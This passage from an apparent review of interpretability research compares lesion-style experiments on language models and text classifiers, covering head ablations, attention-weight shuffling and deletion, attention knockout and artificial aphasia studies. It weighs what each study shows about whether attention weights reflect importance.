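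Longer texts show what the token heads normally contribute. With 32 of them removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, changing "a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb" to "from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". Llama-3-8b, with the same number removed, rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent single expression. These errors resemble reading "parrot" for CANARY because they preserve the meaning but lose the form. They also show that measuring accuracy only on single words can miss a loss.

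The dissociation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept heads also damaged the copying of nonsense, and the two rankings shared more of their top heads than in the Llama models. In Pythia-6.9b, removing the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two routes may be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. This is only a guess, because there are only four models and they differ in many other ways. The double dissociation is therefore well supported for the Llama models, but it is doubtful that it holds for transformers in general.

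### When lesions miss a difference

Translation also depends on function-vector heads. Their outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving antonyms, and adding those outputs while the model processes another prompt can make it perform the same task. Feucht and colleagues found that removing these heads made the models worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, as removing concept heads did. From the lesions alone, the two sets of heads would seem to do the same job. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had the highest function-vector score.

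Patching showed that the two sets of heads have different roles. Accuracy scores could not distinguish the two lesions, because a translation fails if either the word or the language is wrong. The researchers took the concept heads' outputs from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the function-vector heads' outputs from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the word it was translating but gave it in English. The concept heads thus carry the meaning, and the function-vector heads help set the language. Function-vector patching failed for some languages, however, and did not make the model switch from Chinese to Italian.

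### Heads chosen by attention, heads chosen by effect

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Many researchers had credited induction heads for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads purely from attention weights and function-vector heads by their causal effect. To find induction heads, they showed each model the same 50 random tokens twice and measured how much weight each head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for each task, inserted the average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how far this restored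 the correct answer.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were related. In most models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

This relation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten worked examples fell further than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the test but kept any head in the top 2% for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing the same number of random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction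 heads still lowered accuracy severely. The earlier damage had come mainly from heads with both properties, much as a stroke that spreads into a neighbouring region can make the wrong region look responsible.

A different measure, the token-loss difference, gave the opposite result. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a token, and this score is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. A high score means that the model predicts much better with more text to draw on. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Together, the two measures show a crossover. Yin and Steinhardt removed the same number of heads in both lesions and compared each with random lesions of the same size.

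However, a lesion can make a model much worse at prediction without lowering its token-loss difference. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. A lesion that raises both losses by 0.5 leaves the difference at 0.4, and a lesion that raises the earlier loss more than the later one increases it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase the difference, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more tokens left for which copying from earlier text can help.

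The proof that a single resource cannot cause a crossover assumes that more of the resource never lowers a score. The token-loss difference violates this assumption, so Yin and Steinhardt's crossover is weaker evidence for two mechanisms than a crossover between two accuracies would be. They also selected the function-vector heads for their effect on tasks similar to the test tasks, which gave those heads an advantage on few-shot accuracy, although they did keep the selection and test tasks separate.

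Even so, the experiment shows that attention weights can correctly describe where a head attends and still be a poor guide to which tasks depend on it. In the larger models, heads chosen for a striking attention pattern were barely more important for few-shot accuracy than random heads, once the researchers spared the heads that also scored highly on a causal test.

Induction heads and function-vector heads may not be separate types. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads started with strong induction scores, which then declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a precursor to a more effective mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions at once, with a more varied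 attention pattern hiding the induction. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still damaged performance substantially.

### Neurons for one task, removed during another

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for dissociations among many more tasks. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They lesioned neurons in the feed-forward stages, not attention heads, so the results are not direct evidence about attention weights. But the design is the closest yet to testing a large group of patients on a full battery of tasks.

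Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different right answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". For every neuron $i$, the researchers estimated how much its response to the difference affected the answer:

$$\mathrm{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\nabla_i \mathcal{L}.$$

The bracket is the change in the neuron's activity between the two prompts, and $\nabla_i \mathcal{L}$ is how sensitive the model's preference between the two answers is to that activity. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the prompts and the model's preference depends on that activity. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

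They then damaged the neurons for one task while the model performed another. For example, during a question about buoyancy, they could give the neurons for subject–verb agreement the activity those neurons would have had on the alternative buoyancy question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The researchers left out cases where the damaged neurons had been chosen for the task being tested. This avoids the near-circularity of choosing heads because they copy nonsense and then testing them on copying nonsense.

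| Domain | Own tasks, own domain's neurons damaged | Other domains' tasks, same neurons damaged | Own tasks, other domains' neurons damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Comparing the second column with the last shows the crossover, in which each domain's tasks lost more accuracy from damage to their own domain's neurons than from damage to the other domains' neurons. For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant in either direction. Each lesion damaged the same number of neurons, but the formal-reasoning lesion reduced accuracy in its own domain four times as much as the social lesion did in its own. This difference in severity cannot explain the separation of language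 from the other domains, because those gaps are large in both directions.

The results depend heavily on the replacement values. Giving neurons the activity from the alternative question removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with average activity instead. The fall within language shrank from 19.6 points to 6.2, and the fall within physical reasoning shrank from 14.9 to 1.8. In both cases, the fall on other domains' tasks was 0.6. The differences remained significant, but a gap of about one point is weak evidence that physical reasoning is a module.

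The word "modular" also suggests sharper boundaries than the overlap figures support. The researchers divided the number of neurons that two tasks shared by the number in at least one of the two sets. The average was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. If the sets were of equal size, two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their neurons, and two tasks from different domains about 6%. Most of a task's most important neurons were therefore not common to its domain. When the researchers widened the lesions in Qwen2.5-32B to the top 5% of neurons, the damage spread, and accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. Partly specialised neurons with graded overlap would explain all these figures without four distinct systems.

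Similar wording could also make tasks share neurons. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, and tasks about emotions share a vocabulary. Han and colleagues compared the prompts using several measures of semantic similarity. Grouping tasks by their neurons recovered the four domains much better than grouping them by the best of these measures (0.78 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Being in the same domain still predicted how much two tasks' neurons overlapped after they controlled for similarity, though the effect was smallest with the richest measure. So wording explains some of the grouping, but probably not all of it.

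GPT-2 small provided another check on whether the datasets alone had created the four groups. If they had, GPT-2 should have shown the same groups. It performs well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. But it is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so its size could also explain the difference.

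### Artificial aphasias

Clinicians classify aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, by the kinds of errors patients make. Researchers have begun to classify the errors of damaged language models the same way. The largest such study, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 112,426 outputs from five models of about a billion parameters each. The researchers zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the entries in one matrix of one layer at a time. They tested four matrices from the attention stage ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$) and three from the feed-forward stage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, false starts and invented words.

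Feed-forward lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs and attention lesions in 56.8%, so the two were nearly equal in overall severity. To compare the kinds of symptoms, Roll and colleagues paired lesions by model, layer and amount of damage and calculated a distance between the two profiles:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(p_k^{\text{feed-forward}} - p_k^{\text{attention}}\big)^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the percentage of outputs with symptom $k$. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, more than chance would explain, and it rose to 8.05 points when the researchers destroyed the whole matrix.

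They controlled for severity more carefully than the other studies here did. The profiles still differed after they matched lesions for the length of the outputs (3.25 points) or the total number of symptoms (4.60 points). In two models they also matched lesions by how much each lesion disturbed the next-token probabilities and the final layer's activity. The typical distance there was about 27 points, but this figure isn't comparable to the 3.73 because it compares single lesions tested on only 20 prompts, where chance differences are large.

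A double dissociation requires the two profiles to differ in both directions, with some symptoms clearly more common after feed-forward lesions and others after attention lesions. The eight largest differences that Roll and colleagues list are all for symptoms that were more common after feed-forward lesions. The largest, for unclear meaning, is 2.72 points. These eight account for about 97% of $d^2$, so no other symptom can differ by more than about 0.7 points. Roll and colleagues conclude that attention damage disproportionately affects fluency and the sounds of words, but false starts, which they class as a fluency symptom, were more common after feed-forward lesions. The evidence fits two different mixtures of symptoms better than two separate abilities.

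Within the attention stage, lesions to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ had similar effects, as did lesions to $W_V$ and $W_O$. This grouping matches the split between where a head draws information from ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) and what information it moves ($W_V$ and $W_O$). Setting all of $W_K$ to zero makes every score equal, so the heads spread their attention evenly but still move information. Roll and colleagues treat this finer grouping as speculative.

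Symptoms also depended on which layers were lesioned. Grammatical and semantic symptoms were most common after early lesions, while symptoms affecting fluency and word sounds were most common after lesions about 60% of the way through the layers. This looks more like a dissociation between sites, but early lesions were also more damaging overall. Symptoms that appear only under heavy damage would therefore be most common after early lesions even if every layer had the same function.

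Damaged models failed quite differently from patients. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech, most of them from people with aphasia, for the same symptoms they had scored in the models. Unclear meaning appeared in 45.2% of the human samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs, while repetitive loops appeared in 10.9% of the human samples and 43.4% of the models' outputs. In a smaller set scored by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 model texts. Matching a damaged model to the nearest type of patient can therefore hide large differences.

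Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They disrupted the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, then gave it picture-naming and sentence-completion tests designed for stroke patients. They had already used patient data to fit equations that predict the site of brain damage from the types of errors a person makes. They used these equations to predict a lesion from the model's errors in each condition, then compared it with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance in 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence conditions.

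This shows that the model's errors often fell within the range of human errors. It shows much less about how the model is organised, because all the information linking errors to brain sites came from patients. The equations would match humanlike errors from any source, even an actor imitating a patient, to a plausible site in the brain. The result does not conflict with that of Roll and colleagues, who compared many more symptoms and did not restrict the comparison to the most similar patients.

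*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal produces a chosen type of aphasia. The targets included Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers, with an extra category for garbled text that no patient would produce. They removed each head on its own, ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier then favoured the target, and removed more and more of them until the target's probability passed 0.5. They then restored every head they could without losing the effect.

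The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, storytelling task and target, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. A similar search guided by resemblance to patients' transcripts succeeded in only two. Removing the right set of attention heads can therefore produce quite specific failures.

The contrast between a Broca's set and a Wernicke's set is weak evidence of a double dissociation because the method makes the crossover automatic. The classifier's probabilities sum to 1, so a text that it rates above 0.5 for Broca's aphasia must fall below 0.5 for Wernicke's. Both labels also describe performance on the same storytelling task, and the researchers did not match the lesions for severity. The search selects striking outcomes from a very large number of possible lesions. Plaut saw the same danger in studies of single patients. The sets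 for different types of aphasia also overlapped heavily, and the effects of the lesions carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. These findings would fit a single entangled system that breaks down differently depending on which heads are missing, and the researchers describe the architecture as densely entangled.

### Two abilities read from one set of probabilities

Brain damage can destroy a person's ability to read but not to write (pure alexia), or to write but not to read (pure agraphia). In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) set out to test whether comprehension and production instead fail together in language models. After two redesigns, Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the behavioural measures and explained why they could not work.

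The comprehension test asked whether a model gave the right continuation a higher probability than a wrong one. After "The keys on the table", for example, "are" should be more probable than "is". The production test asked whether the model would write the right word if it always chose the most probable token. But a token that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the one wrong alternative:

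$$t = \arg\max_v p(v) \;\Rightarrow\; p(t) \ge p(w) \text{ for every } w.$$

Except in exact ties, a model that passes the production test must also pass the comprehension test. A model can pass comprehension and fail production, for example if it gives "and" a probability of 0.5, "are" 0.3 and "is" 0.1. The counterpart of pure alexia, in which a patient can write but not read, is therefore impossible by definition, whatever the network is like inside. Because this half of the double dissociation could never appear, its absence would not be evidence for a single system.

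Graded scores avoid this problem but create others. To say that a lesion harms comprehension more than production, a researcher has to put the two kinds of damage on a common scale. A few lesions did far more damage than the rest, and with every linear rescaling Saldaña Ulloa tried, the larger kind of damage dominated the result. Ranking the damage solved this, but ranks have a maximum. With many lesions to compare, chance alone produced values close to that maximum, so no real effect could stand out. Saldaña Ulloa had no meaningful way to match severity.

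Both graded scores also contained the log-probability of the right token, $\log p(t)$. For example, if comprehension is $\log p(t) - \log p(w)$ and production is $\log p(t)$, a lesion that lowers $\log p(t)$ by 2 without changing $\log p(w)$ lowers both scores by 2, so the two abilities seem to fail together. Saldaña Ulloa found that this shared term explained most of the variation in both scores and had created the coupling that the paper first reported.

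Separately, it still holds that in Pythia models, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns vectors back into token scores are related but far from identical. That comparison describes the geometry of the weights and does not establish whether damaging the model could separate reading from writing.

The copying experiment by Feucht and colleagues avoids these traps because its two tasks, copying nonsense and translating words, use different prompts and have different right answers. Success on one task does not logically guarantee success on the other, so either half of the double dissociation could have failed to appear.

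## Experiments that delete or rearrange attention weights

Removing a head can show that a task needs the head, but not that its attention weights were highest on the words that mattered most to the output. To test that, researchers have to delete some of the weights or move them to other words, and see whether the output changes as it should if the weights reflect each word's importance. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and used recurrent text classifiers, an older kind of network than the transformer.

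A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries memory from each word to the next. Most of the classifiers in these experiments process the text in both directions, so the vector at each position, called a hidden state, can hold information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer gives each hidden state $h_t$ one weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier classifies the text using the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Each text has only one set of weights to plot as a heatmap, so there is no need to choose among hundreds of heads.

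### Weights compared with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such classifiers on tasks that ranged from judging film reviews to recognising diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. They compared each word's attention weight with its leave-one-out effect and with its gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word. To measure agreement between two rankings of the words, they used Kendall's $\tau$:

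$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of words in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. These are some of the averages:

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, no recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
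| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The ranges cover the two answers a classifier could give. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.30 means that attention and leave-one-out rank 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The last column is for a simpler classifier that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agree much better with the gradients.

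Part of the disagreement could be noise. Most words in a long review hardly matter, so their ranking is almost arbitrary, and $\tau$ counts them as much as the important ones. Jain and Wallace reply that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. But Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree with the other measures about the top few words.

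We should also expect some disagreement because leave-one-out removes a word's traces from every hidden state, while an attention weight applies to only one.

### Rearranging the weights

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For one scathing film review, the classifier gave a large weight to the word "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

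Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output almost unchanged. For classification tasks, the new output had to stay within 0.01 of the old one. For the same film review, they found weights concentrated on "was" that still produced an output of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict. For many texts, the difference between the alternative and original weights was close to 0.69, the maximum possible on the scale they used.

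Shuffling is a severe lesion because it changes nearly every weight, yet it often had only a tiny effect. It changed the output a great deal for texts that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these texts indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the classifier fails if it does not attend to them. But each task had a separately trained classifier, so the contrast between diabetes and the other tasks is not a dissociation.

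The experiment also had no control lesion. It did not compare moving heavy weights with moving light ones, so it can show whether the arrangement of the weights matters but not whether the heaviest weights matter most.

### Whether the substitute weights were fair

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the shuffling and the search. The parameters that produce the attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and inserted weights that the network might never produce. Other lesions raise the same concern when their replacement values put a network into an unnatural state. The search could also find a new set of weights for every text, and a typical IMDB review has 179 weights that need only add up to one suitable number.

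Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a network may still have used its original way of reaching an output even if an alternative exists. Similarly, in the two-route account of reading, someone who could have sounded out MINT by rule may still have recognised the whole word.

They first tested whether the tasks needed learned attention by training classifiers whose attention weights were always equal. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.

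| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned weights barely helped with the two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those tasks from the debate. This filter is sensible, but it isn't a lesion, because the classifier was trained with equal weights from the start. It can learn to do the task without learned weights, much as Lashley's rats could learn a maze while blind. The table therefore shows which tasks require learned attention, but it doesn't show which trained classifiers rely on it.

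For a fairer version of the search, they trained whole networks to imitate the original outputs while attending elsewhere. Each network minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the new network and $b$ the original. TVD measures the difference between their outputs, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards more unusual weights. Now the network had to compute its own weights, with one set of parameters for all texts.

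Such networks do exist. On IMDB, one kept an F1 score of 0.905 although its weights differed from the original ones by 0.615, out of a maximum of 0.69. On the diabetes task, a difference of 0.646 lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. So Jain and Wallace were right that very different weights can support the same decisions, though this was harder to achieve than their search had suggested, and on some tasks performance fell.

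Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test asked whether the original weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple model that processes each word on its own, with no access to the neighbouring words, and made it combine the words using weights from elsewhere:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
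| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original weights helped the simple model more than weights it learned itself. The substitute weights made it much worse on three tasks, but on anemia they scored slightly higher than the originals (0.932 against 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the anemia texts usually contain a few informative words, which makes good weights hard to replace, and that the substitutes for anemia were closer to the originals (about 0.58 on the scale, against more than 0.61 elsewhere). This explanation may be right, but a gap of 0.03 is small, and they proposed it after seeing the result.

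The guided model's results show that the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that the recurrent network depends on that information. The substitute weights for IMDB illustrate this difference between containing information and using it. They worked very well in their own network, whose hidden states include context, but poorly in a model that received only single words.

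### Deleting the heaviest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran the experiment that most resembles a conventional lesion study. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran only the final classification step. The hidden states stayed the same, so any effect came from the attention layer rather than earlier layers. This test is less demanding than Jain and Wallace's because the weights have to reflect only the importance of the hidden states, not of the original words.

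Serrano and Smith's main classifiers attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and they lesioned only the weights on sentences. The classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings in reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. For each text, Serrano and Smith deleted the largest weight and, as a control, another weight chosen at random.

The heaviest weight nearly always had a larger effect on the output than the other weight. When it did not, the two weights were usually close in size. We would expect this if attention weights indicate importance. But the difference in effect was often close to zero even when the heaviest weight exceeded the other by 0.4, a large gap for weights that sum to 1.

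Deleting the heaviest weight changed the classifier's answer on about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, while deleting a random one changed it on about 2% to 5%. On 84% to 90% of texts, neither deletion changed the answer. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these classifiers typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. A likely reason is that several sentences in a question about sport each reveal the topic, so the classifier can still identify it without any one of them.

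If backups hide the effect of deleting one weight, deleting more should reveal it. Serrano and Smith therefore removed weights one after another until the model's decision changed. They tried four orders: heaviest first, random, by gradient (how strongly the decision responds to a small change in that weight), and by gradient multiplied by weight. If a ranking reflects importance well, deleting weights in that order should change the decision after few deletions.

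Deleting attention weights from largest to smallest often changed the classifier's answer sooner than deleting them at random, but it was far from the best order. For each of the 16 classifiers with hidden states that draw on neighbouring words, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. For ten of these classifiers, the gradient order needed fewer deletions on more than half of all texts. The gradient order ignores the size of the weights, so it should have needed more deletions if size were the best guide to importance.

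Some of the classifiers attended directly to every word of a text, often hundreds. When these classifiers were recurrent networks, Serrano and Smith frequently had to delete a large share of the words before the answer changed. Most of the deleted words had tiny weights and would have looked blank on a heatmap.

The results depended heavily on what came before the attention layer. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent stage with one that looked only at each word's nearest neighbours, answers flipped after far fewer deletions. When they removed that stage, answers flipped after fewer still, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Jain and Wallace had found the same contrast with a simpler classifier. Both studies suggest that a recurrent network spreads a word's information across many hidden states.

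The type of attention layer may matter too. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) used most of the same tasks, grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight, and estimated how much information each group carried about the classifier's output. In recurrent classifiers with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network, higher-ranked hidden states consistently tended to carry more. Rank was a poorer guide to this information with scaled dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use. It was also unreliable when weights were nearly equal. These results again concern the information in the hidden states, not what the output depends on, but they are a reason to distrust small differences in brightness on a heatmap.

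### Attention knockout in transformers

Deleting one weight is a much smaller lesion in a transformer than in these classifiers, because transformers have many attention layers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced a broader lesion, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They masked the edge from one position to another before the softmax in every head of several neighbouring layers, so the first position received nothing directly from the second in those layers.

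The researchers used the method to study how models recall facts. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the remaining words express the relation, and the answer is "Apple". They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 such prompts that it had completed correctly. They blocked the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to either the subject or the other words. Each lesion covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and they moved it step by step through the network.

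Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. The other words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence. This suggests that the last position first collects information about what the question asks for and then uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

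In a follow-up test, Geva and colleagues converted each attention stage's output at the last position into token scores and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. In intact GPT-2, the two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other words reduced it to 31.5%. When the last position could attend only to itself and to the subject's final token, the figure was 44.4%, so those two positions supply much of the information needed for the answer.

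Cuts to different kinds of edges and in different layers serve as controls for one another, which is better than having no control lesion. The result somewhat resembles a double dissociation, since damage peaks in different layers for the subject and for the other words. But the researchers measured only one behaviour, recalling the fact. They also cut all edges to certain words, regardless of attention weight, so knockout shows which connections the answer depends on but not whether those connections would stand out on an attention heatmap.

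Information can also get around a blocked edge if another position copied the subject's content in an earlier layer, because the last position can then read it from there. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once to make this less likely, but when a knockout does little damage, the information may still have reached the last position by another route.

### How later researchers used knockout

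Researchers have since applied the method beyond text. *Map the Flow* (2025) describes its use in models that answer questions about videos, and *VLA-Trace* (2026) in models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's actions. In *VLA-Trace*, the researchers block a pathway in every layer to test whether the model needs it, and in a moving window of layers to limit information reaching its destination by other routes. In models that process sound, an answer may draw on the audio directly or on words of the prompt that have already absorbed information from it. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) uses knockout to compare these two routes. The researchers mainly tested examples that the intact model reliably got right, because a lesion cannot reveal much about an ability that was already unreliable.

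The size of a knockout effect also depends on how researchers express it. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the change in average log-probability per token as a percentage of its original size:

$$\Delta_\% = \frac{\bar{\ell}_m - \bar{\ell}_0}{|\bar{\ell}_0|} \times 100,$$

where $\bar{\ell}_0$ is the value before the lesion and $\bar{\ell}_m$ the value after it. If the lesion lowers the log-probability by 0.1, that is a 50% fall for a confident model that started at −0.2, but only a 10% fall for a model that started at −1. A comparison between models, or between tasks of unequal difficulty, can therefore reflect confidence rather than damage. The researchers also note that knockout effects depend on the prompt and on the chosen window of layers.

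Some recent studies have stronger controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between named options, blocks ten kinds of edge, such as those from an option's marker to its name or to its description. It compares lesions in the same layers because any knockout disturbs the computation to some extent.

Knockout can also improve a model's performance. *Back to the Question* (2026) studies errors that models make because of irrelevant images, and reports how many disappear when the researchers block attention to those images. Some attention edges therefore affect the output by making it worse. A heatmap cannot distinguish them from useful edges, and they are counterexamples to the assumption that having more of a component never makes performance worse.

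The lesion that most disrupts factual recall may differ between model families. Geva and colleagues found that removing the early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 cut the number of subject-related words encoded there by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contribute more to factual recall at that position than the feed-forward stages.

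### Choosing heads by their weights and then cutting edges

None of these knockout experiments used attention weights to decide where to cut. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, did. They gave models questions about who should be chosen for a role connected with, say, the Holi festival: an Indian person, a Cambodian person, or either. The benchmark counts the Indian person as the right answer. For each question they made a mismatched version in which neither person had a link to the festival. They scored a model's preference for "either" as

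$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{either})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})},$$

and called the difference between the two versions the binding strength. It shows how far the matching identity moves the model away from "either".

To find the relevant heads, they recorded each head's attention weights from the words for a person to the words for the festival. They then trained a simple classifier to tell matched from mismatched prompts using only those weights, and kept the two or three heads per model that the classifier relied on most consistently. In the main lesion, they cut the edges from the matching person to the festival in those heads. In one control they cut the edges from the other person, and in another they cut the matching person's edges in randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

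The table shows the change in binding strength for the four instruction-tuned models. The last column shows the effect on a second task, in which the researchers asked the models directly which identity is most associated with the festival.

| Model | Matching person's edges cut | Other person's edges cut | Direct question, matching edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −26.6% |
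| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | −4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | −31.1% |
| Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −12.3% |

Cutting the same edges in random heads changed binding strength by about zero on average, and none of the 400 random lesions matched the main one. The effect returned gradually as the edges were restored. So in these models, attention weights led the researchers to edges that the output depended on. This is the most direct support for reading attention weights causally among the transformer experiments here.

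Floro and Benedetto acknowledge limits to this support. They chose heads that distinguished matched from mismatched prompts and then tested them on the same distinction, so the test was not fully independent, although the selection did not favour the matching person's edges over the other person's. More than three-quarters of the binding strength also remained after the lesion, which could be due to heads not identified from the weights, feed-forward neurons or self-repair.

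The second task let the researchers test for a dissociation, and they did not find one. In three of the four models, cutting the edges hurt performance on the direct question at least as much as on the choice. When the researchers repeated the search for heads on the direct questions, they found mostly the same heads.

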